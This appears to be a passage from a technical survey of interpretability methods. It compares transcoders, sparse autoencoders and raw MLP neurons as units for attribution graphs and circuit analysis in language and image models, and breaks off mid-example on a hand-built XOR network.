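An *attribution graph* combines many of these contributions for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each node contributes to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version now in common use. They mostly worked with cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, but the method is simpler with one transcoder per layer:

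1. Run the original model on the prompt and record every attention weight, every rescaling factor and every MLP output.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder. At each position, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as a fixed vector.
3. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
4. Starting from a predicted token, compute the contribution of every earlier node, then repeat this for the nodes that contributed.

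After the third step, the features are the only nonlinear part left. Each feature's pre-activation is then exactly a constant plus the sum of its incoming edge weights. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the combined strength of all linear paths from the source to the target. These paths run directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

The graph has nodes for features, the tokens' starting vectors, the possible output tokens, and the differences added back in the second step. The nodes for these differences, called *error nodes*, send edges to other nodes but receive none, because nothing in the graph explains the differences.

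Consider an invented feature that means "a plural verb comes next", at the position of "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". Its pre-activation might break down like this:

| Source | Activation | Strength of path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural noun" at "keys", through one head | 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.2 |
| "Singular noun" at "cabinet", directly | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Starting vectors of the tokens | | | 0.2 |
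| Error nodes | | | 0.3 |
| Constant | | | −0.1 |

The total is 1.0, so the feature is active. Most of the positive contribution comes from "keys", through a head with an attention weight of 0.6. The graph doesn't show why the head attended to "keys", though attending to it is arguably the harder part of getting the verb right.

The modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt being analyzed. The error nodes guarantee this however poor the transcoders are, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoders work like the MLPs. The share of the graph that depends on error nodes is more informative.

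Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of errors. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. In an example graph from an 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders with 10 million features in total had a completeness score of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37, so nearly two thirds of the influence started at error nodes. Losses compound over successive steps. If 78% of the influence remains after each step, only about 37% remains after four.

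Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour.

Per-layer transcoders remain in use for this purpose. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each to find circuits in the Qwen-3 language models. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, extended the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images by removing noise in several steps. FLUX.1 processes text and image patches in separate streams that exchange information through attention. For features in the text stream, other features accounted for 84 percent of the pre-activation, leaving aside a constant. For features in the image stream, they accounted for 46 percent and error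 nodes for 30 percent. (The error nodes here also include branches that the search did not follow.)

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is more useful than a ranking of features by activation, which needs no transcoder. FLUX.1 tends to paint a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed an image feature for "red" together with three text features, and varied how they chose the three. Over 240 images per method, suppressing text features chosen from the attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82.1 percent of cases, against 76.7 percent for text features that were often active at the same time as "red". This difference is not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 percent of images against 21.7 percent. The graph therefore helped, but less than one might hope given the work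 of building it.

### Comparing the two on ordinary models

Transcoders would be less attractive for these uses if they gave worse descriptions than SAEs, and early studies disagreed about whether they do. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on three language models with about 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the sparsity penalty. They inserted each into its model and measured how much the prediction loss rose. At the same L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, because the team had limited computing power, they used the same learning rate for both methods, which they had chosen by testing transcoders.

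They also judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which method had produced them. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

*Gemma Scope* reports the opposite result. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing an MLP's output with a transcoder's prediction raised the loss more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction. Shi and colleagues note that this held at all six layers tested, and that training choices may explain part of the disagreement, since either team could have tuned its settings for one method.

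Gemma's gated MLPs are also a reason to expect a different result. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and a ReLU feature with a single reading can only approximate that product. An SAE avoids this problem because its input is the MLP's output. With enough active features, it could copy any output exactly without modelling the MLP. An SAE could therefore have a lower loss even if the transcoder describes the computation better.

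Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the methods on five aspects of quality and proposed a variant, the *skip transcoder*:

ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The extra matrix W_skip adds a linear function of the input. Near any given input, a ReLU MLP behaves like a linear map that may have a high rank, but a transcoder with 32 active features behaves like a linear map of rank at most 32. W_skip can supply the rest of the linear map, so the features can model the nonlinear part.

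The team measured interpretability with two tests that both start from a description of a feature written by a language model. In the detection test, the same model then uses the description to decide which texts activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. For Pythia-160M, a small research model, with 32,768 features of which 32 were active, the results were:

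| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The paper's title is accurate about interpretability, but the plain transcoder did slightly worse than the SAE on loss. The gap was wider with 64 active features, at 1.46 percent for the transcoder and 0.79 percent for the SAE. Only the skip transcoder did better than the SAE on every measure.

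On three larger models, the team compared only SAEs and skip transcoders, and skip transcoders again had higher interpretability scores and smaller increases in loss. The result for Gemma 2 2B deserves some caution because its SAEs may not have trained well. At the four layers reported in detail, they explained only 17 to 22 percent of the variance in their input, while the SAEs for Pythia-160M explained between 76 and 99 percent.

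The higher interpretability scores are weaker evidence about computation than they look, because Heap and colleagues found that scores of this kind often barely distinguish trained networks from random ones. The scores also don't account for the skip connection's computation, which goes through W_skip, a single dense matrix that nobody has divided into features. Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to later work.

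The comparison on FLUX.1 controls best for differences in training. Mazur and colleagues chose an early, a middle and a late block, and trained three transcoders and three SAEs for each of the two streams in each block. The transcoders and SAEs had the same architecture and training settings, and differed only in their input. In all six cases, transcoders had similar or slightly lower error at the same L0. Switching from SAEs to transcoders therefore seems to lose little or no accuracy if both are trained equally well, and differences in training probably explain claims of a large advantage for either.

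### A language model with known neurons

None of these comparisons shows whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows the right features of an ordinary language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model for which there is an answer. It is a small transformer with five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

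y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

with K = 8, so only eight neurons are active at a time. Every MLP output is the sum of eight columns of V_out, each scaled by a neuron's activation, and the researchers know which eight.

Because so few are active at once, the neurons have to specialise. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the lesson at the end of a story. On a test that uses written descriptions to predict when a neuron is active, these neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing.

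Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. The squared error, normalized by output size, was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. The average cosine similarity between each true output vector and its nearest decoder vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. With 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, this average would be about 0.24.

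The test may favour the transcoder because it has the same form as the layer. Both apply a linear map, keep the eight largest values and apply another linear map, so a transcoder with the layer's own weights would have no error.

Korznikov and colleagues give two replies. First, the test also suits the SAE, because its basic assumption, that each vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions, is exactly true in this model. Second, they changed the number of active features to 4 and 16 and tried two other ways of enforcing sparsity, so that the transcoder no longer had quite the same form as the layer. The transcoder still did better each time. With four active features, its similarity was 0.661, compared with 0.378 for the SAE.

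The first reply is only partly convincing. The true directions would make a perfect decoder for the SAE, but the SAE also needs an encoder that can find the eight active directions among 8,192 by applying one linear map to a 256-dimensional vector in which they all overlap. Such a map may not exist. The transcoder receives x, and the network's own V_in is a linear map that finds the active directions from x. Part of the transcoder's advantage therefore comes from having the same input as the neurons. That advantage should carry over to ordinary MLPs, whose neurons also receive x.

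The second reply shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact sparsity rule. But every variant had one linear reading per feature and as many features as neurons. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two readings, and in an ordinary model nobody knows how many features to use. So the experiment is good evidence that predicting outputs from inputs recovers more of a layer's units than reconstructing outputs does, at least where single features can represent those units. It is unclear how large the difference is in a current language model.

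The transcoder had the right form, the right number of features and an error of about 1 percent, but the cosine similarity between its features and the layer's neurons was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The similarity for the input vectors was lower, at 0.564. A transcoder can therefore predict a layer's output very accurately with features that are only moderately similar to the layer's neurons.

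A second experiment with the same model shows how different sparse and ordinary neurons can be. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, without limiting how many could be active. Its error was 0.078. They then measured each ordinary neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 ordinary neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity linked to a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each ordinary neuron's activity. One ordinary neuron responded to body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

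This supports the usual account of polysemantic neurons as compressed versions of many sparse features. It also means two layers can compute nearly the same function with very different neurons. A harder and more realistic test would be to train a transcoder on the compressed layer and check whether it recovers the 8,192 original neurons.

### The same outputs by different steps

Olah's absolute-value model isolates this problem in a case simple enough to follow by hand. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU neurons per number:

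y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network finds almost exactly the right features, one for each neuron. (Olah used a penalty based on the tanh function, which comes closer to counting active features than the L1 penalty does. With L1, the transcoder tended to learn duplicates.)

Olah then made one input appear over and over:

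p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The network treats p like any other input. Three neurons are active, one for each 1. But when p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that recognises p as a whole and produces the complete answer:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p·x is 3 when the input is p, so the activation is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. The feature is almost always inactive on other inputs, because it activates only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. Even if all three were always nonzero, this would happen for only one random input in 48.

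The sparsity penalty favours the false feature because memorising p takes one active feature, while describing it correctly takes three. The transcoder's features for the three individual numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on p. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, memorisation depended on the product of the two. Memorising p helps only when p is repeated and active features are penalised.

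The mistake shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first number in p falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's output changes to (0.9, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The memorising feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so the feature produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, …). The transcoder's second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input, although the network's do not.

The Jacobians at p make the same point. For the first three numbers, the network and the memorising feature give

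| Network | Memorising feature |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

Each row shows how one output responds to the three inputs. A possible remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective. The memorising feature then incurs a large penalty, because six of the nine entries in its Jacobian are wrong. In Olah's experiment the feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted.

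It only partly solves the problem, because barely active features can still produce the right slopes and superposition makes an exact match undesirable. The tanh penalty reduces the first problem, but researchers don't know how close a match to aim for.

It is also hard to say how common such false features are in practice. Language models train on plenty of repeated text, such as licences and standard web page notices, and transcoders usually train on similar data. The language model may well have memorised that text too, in which case a transcoder feature that recognises it is faithful. A feature that responds to a single passage could therefore reflect memorisation by the model or only by the transcoder. To tell which, researchers have to change the passage a little and compare how the model and the transcoder respond.

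The mismatch appears substantial in a real model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. Superposition would keep the similarity below 1 even for a good transcoder, but nearly all of the agreement came from features that copy individual neurons.

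## MLP neurons as the unit

A transcoder learns new units for a layer that already has neurons as units. The neurons are part of the network's weights, they need no extra training, and a description that keeps all of them has no error. Researchers have mostly avoided using them because many neurons are polysemantic and because explanations built from neurons seemed to need far too many of them. Recent work undermines the second reason and weakens the first.

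### A benchmark that favoured learned features

Much of the evidence against neurons came from grammar. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave a small language model, Pythia-70M, the beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". They then looked for a *circuit*, here a small set of units that accounts for the preference. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and ran the model. *Faithfulness* is the share of the preference that survives:

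faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the preference, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the preference is 5 in M, 4 in C and 1 in ∅, faithfulness is 0.75.

Fewer than 100 nodes (SAE features and error terms) explained most of the preference, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. But a footnote in the paper defines "neuron" as any coordinate of the vectors under study, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. These vectors were attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so none of these "neurons" was an MLP neuron in the usual sense.

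Arora and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B and added the real neurons, meaning the hidden activations before the down-projection. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it, with the sentences in each pair differing only in whether a noun is singular or plural. At similar faithfulness, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

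The site matters so much because of the down-projection. Suppose agreement depended on a single neuron, whose activation is one number. The down-projection multiplies that number by a column of 4,096 weights, which spreads the same information over 4,096 coordinates, and a circuit then has to include a large share of them to preserve it. The scores of individual units fit this account. A few neurons had very high scores, and these were spread through the depth of the model, while the high-scoring MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

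### Relevance patching

Changing the site left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. The rest of the gap came from the method that chose which units to include.

*Activation patching* measures a unit's effect directly, by replacing its activation with the value from the other sentence in the pair and running the model again. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token position, so patching each one separately would take far too many runs. Multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of m with respect to it estimates all the effects at once. But the gradient at one point predicts the effect of a larger change poorly if the function is curved. *Integrated gradients*, the method in both studies so far, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. This is slower and still imprecise in deep models.

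*Relevance patching*, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced it, and Arora and colleagues developed the same idea at about the same time. The score of a neuron v is

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x is the original sentence and x′ is the other one. RelP takes the derivative in a simplified copy of the model, which holds three things at the values they had on x:

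- every attention weight
- the factor by which each layer rescales its input
- the sigmoid part of each neuron's Swish function

This leaves a gated neuron as a constant times the product of its two readings of the stream, g and u. If g = 2, u = 3 and the constant is 1, the neuron's activation is 6. The slope is 3 with respect to g and 2 with respect to u, so multiplying each reading by its slope gives 6 and 6. These add up to 12, twice the activation being explained. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product. Without this *half rule*, a path through ten gated layers would be given 1,024 times too much weight.

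Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the scores against activation patching on sentences like "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", where the model should predict "Tom". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the scores' correlation with the patching results was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. That gap was an extreme case. When Arora and colleagues tried RelP on a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, its average score was no better than that of a simple gradient method.

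RelP clearly improved the circuits made of neurons but only slightly improved those made of SAE features on MLP outputs, so neurons caught up. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on the grammar benchmark, and setting those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference.

On Llama, the wrong site made circuits of "neurons" about 100 times too large, and the attribution method accounted for the remaining disadvantage. This doesn't show how much of the original gap on Pythia-70M had the same causes, because Pythia-70M is a much smaller model. Still, Arora and colleagues built on the original code and found the same advantage of neurons over MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The advantage also held when they chose the units without using the second sentence of each pair.

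Like attribution graphs, RelP ignores a neuron's influence on where heads attend. But the final test uses the original model, so serious omissions of this kind should have lowered the circuits' faithfulness.

### Reading a neuron circuit

A small circuit is only useful if someone can understand it. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP returned 257 neurons. The team picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions, written by a language model in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Earlier research with cross-layer transcoders on a different model had found the same six groups.

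The researchers then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in line with the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 such questions.

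These results show that single neurons can have a consistent and specific effect. They explain less about the whole circuit, because the 23 neurons are a hand-picked tenth of it and the team had also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Some of the 23 have rather loose descriptions. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

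Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for the grammar task, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

### Are neurons as interpretable as features?

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave neurons the tests that researchers normally reserve for learned dictionaries. The table shows results from two of these tests for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The description score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written description. The probing score is the accuracy of simple classifiers that use a few units to recognise a property such as sentiment.

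| | Description score | Probing score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token nearly closes the gap in description scores. But neurons with random weights do better on probing than those ten, so similar description scores are weak evidence that two kinds of unit are equally good.

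One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin. Eight of the neurons, nine of the SAE features and eleven of the transcoder features responded to a broader concept. The transcoder had fewer units with no clear pattern, 23 compared with 36 for neurons and 35 for the SAE, mainly because more of its features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. The small differences mean little, since one person judged only 50 units of each kind.

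### Splitting a neuron by sign

In Llama, Gemma and other models with gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs may produce the two signs. For example, one neuron in the agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues describe is positive at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden".

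Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. Write g for the neuron's gate reading, w_gate · x, and u for its other reading, w_up · x. When g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is about g · u. Its gradient with respect to the input is then

∇ₓ(g · u) = u · w_gate + g · w_up

If g and u are both about 3, this is 3(w_up + w_gate). If g is 3 and u is −3, it is 3(w_up − w_gate). A strongly active neuron is therefore sensitive to one input direction, which is w_up + w_gate when its activation is positive and w_up − w_gate when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these the neuron's two *effective encoders*. The positive and negative cases use the same column of the down-projection, with opposite signs.

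The approximation works only for strong activations with readings of similar size. In the models examined, most strong activations have a positive gate reading, and the average measured direction roughly matched the prediction in three layers of Gemma 3 4B.

To get sparse units, they keep the k strongest activations at each token, with k between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. The MLP then works like a narrow transcoder that nobody had to train. On Gemma 3 4B this crude version is a poor substitute for the full layer, with an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. A likely reason is that Gemma 3 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski fix this with a learned linear correction:

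ŷ = W_c (W_down h_k) + b

where h_k holds the k activations that remain. The correction starts as the identity matrix. Because it is linear, it amounts to giving every neuron a slightly different output vector. The units keep the network's functional form and input weights, but no longer have exactly its output weights.

The corrected neurons reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, with a lower KL divergence across the models tested. However, they reconstructed the layer's output vector less accurately, with a substantially higher FVU. Adding a linear path from the layer's input and further learned terms for each neuron reduced the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently makes little difference to the model's predictions.

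The comparison probably favors the neurons slightly, because the correction's training objective included the KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct a layer's output. A short final round of training on KL might improve the transcoders too.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs made from neurons with graphs made from transcoders and kept finding the same units in both. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder is close to one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder is close to that neuron's output vector. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

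They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9 percent of the dictionary but 63.8 percent of all activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. The two shares differ because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features. The share of activations varied between transcoders, from 14 to 59 percent with the stricter threshold, averaged over the second half of each model.

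This is compatible with the results of Ye and colleagues, who found that only 3.2 percent of transcoder features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B were closely aligned with a neuron and that 66 percent resembled no neuron at all. They required a cosine similarity above 0.9 for close alignment and counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active. Most features in a dictionary can be unlike any neuron even if the ones active most often are copies of neurons.

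Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that these copies are also the part of a transcoder that reflects the MLP's computation. The Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B comes almost entirely from them. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. In late layers, the strongest neurons without any correction matched or outperformed the full transcoder.

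This test is somewhat biased towards neurons, because a feature that correctly represents a combination of ten neurons will match the MLP's Jacobian less closely than a copy of a single neuron. Even so, 0.05 is very low for the combined effect of all the remaining features.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. Some transcoders used TopK, and others used JumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

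| Transcoder | Features found in both runs | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | at most 13,000 |

For TopK, a dictionary about 30 times larger yields only a little more than twice as many stable features. The final number is close to 20,480, or two for each of the layer's 10,240 neurons. This suggests that neurons are most of what the method can reliably find. The JumpReLU result doesn't fit that conclusion, because more than four fifths of its stable features are not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features. Their abstract describes neuron features as the only ones with a stable counterpart in the MLP, which is too strong until someone works out what those 54,000 or more unexplained features are.

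The encoders' starting directions also affect which features a transcoder learns. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features had turned away from their random starting directions, but the encoders of the other features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of features with at least moderate similarity to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. In a comparison with 32 active features, this change raised the FVU slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209, and lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16. Dictionaries with very different features can therefore score almost equally well on the training objective, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the directions that ordinary training happens to produce.

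### Neurons and features for addition

A test on arithmetic shows how much a model depends on neuron features for a specific task. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues had earlier traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder for features that write to the same part of the residual stream and found 87. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 percent, nearly as much as removing the neurons.

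The paper credits this effect to neuron features, but its own breakdown only partly supports this. Of the 87 features, 63 have output vectors close to those of the addition neurons. Removing only these reduced accuracy to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the authors regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 percent. The simplest explanation is that each group partly compensates for the loss of the other, in which case the 24 do matter.

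### What transcoders find and neurons miss

Two-word phrases are the best case for a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". They checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. It did for 75.6 percent of the phrases when the units came from a Gemma Scope transcoder, and for none when the units were neurons.

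A detector that combined eight neurons from one layer almost always ranked texts containing the phrase "social security" above texts without it, so the neurons do carry the information. But no single neuron specialises in the phrase, and someone reading neurons one at a time would never learn that the model can recognise it.

Much depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7 percent for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once and 2.6 percent for a standard TopK transcoder, although both detected the phrases about equally well. Neurons managed 0.6 percent. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, they reached 20.1 percent.)

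Neurons also remain polysemantic. In one test, a language model saw ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to decide which of the two units a new text activates. When the texts came only from the strongest activations, the model scored about as well on neurons as on transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, its scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. The case for neurons as readable units therefore applies mainly to their strongest activations.

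One example shows what a transcoder can add. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in a late layer:

- one that responds to "red" but also to "transparent"
- one that responds to many colour words
- one that responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy"

A TopK transcoder for the same layer has features whose strongest activations are all on the word "red". The output vector of one of these features is roughly 0.68 times that of the first neuron plus 0.38 times that of the second, with small amounts of two others. This mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's output vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The transcoder seems to have combined several ambiguous neurons into one clear unit, as supporters of transcoders hope. Shabalin and Piotrowski accept this as preliminary evidence that transcoders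 can resolve real polysemanticity.

Neuron features are also less common in early layers than in later ones. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50 percent by the middle of the model. In attribution graphs, they made up at most a third of the units in the early layers of any transcoder tested. Early layers may spread more of their computation over many neurons, so results for late layers don't reliably apply to them.

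Learned features can also produce better attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs from neurons, meaning more of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Graphs from TopK transcoders did not have this advantage. Neuron graphs can still guide interventions. In Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to find 41 neurons linked to expressions of distress, which the model produces when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Reversing and enlarging these neurons' output weights cut the share of conversations with marked distress from 66 to 31 percent without changing scores on two general benchmarks.

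The main evidence that features unlike any neuron are unfaithful comes from the Jacobian comparison, which covers only very small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond to larger interventions. A feature like the one for "red" could have the wrong slope at a given input and still correctly predict the effect of changing the word to "blue".

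## Transcoders that write to several layers

A network can spread one computation over neurons in several layers, and per-layer transcoders then need a separate feature for it in each layer. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) avoids this repetition because each of its features reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This makes its explanations shorter, but they can leave out steps the network takes.

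### One encoder and many decoders

At each layer ℓ, a CLT computes feature activations from the residual stream x_ℓ, just as an ordinary transcoder does:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

The difference is in the output. The CLT predicts the output of the MLP at layer ℓ by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

In a three-layer model, a feature that reads at the first layer has three decoder vectors, and a feature that reads at the last layer has one. The prediction for the third MLP depends on features from all three layers, so researchers have to train all layers of the CLT together. The training objective is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

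The idea comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). All layers add to the same residual stream, so two consecutive layers can act almost like two halves of one wider layer, as long as the second doesn't depend on what the first has just written. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can easily split a step across layers. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each contribute half of a "plural subject" signal, using the same evidence. Per-layer transcoders would need two features, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could use one feature with two decoders.

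A feature may also persist across layers. In one hypothetical example from the same note, a network combines two features into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13 features to describe this, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would need three. But according to the note, the resulting causal description would probably differ from the model's actual causal structure.

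### Shorter graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders on their 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. The CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent with 88 features active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, its most likely next token matched the original model's in half the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

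The gain was clearest in attribution graphs. In the example where per-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.37, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) scored 0.61, although the completeness scores were almost equal (0.78 and 0.80). In another example, the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3 with the CLT.

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how this happens. The per-layer graph has a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaces with features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the underlying model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

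Later comparisons found smaller advantages for CLTs. In a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with about as many parameters, on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. But they did not find the per-layer transcoders dramatically worse, and they say it is still an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. For an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar accuracy whether CLTs or per-layer transcoders replace the MLPs.

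### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

To find out whether a CLT can hide a real step, researchers built a small network by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which reads the results of the first:

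i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
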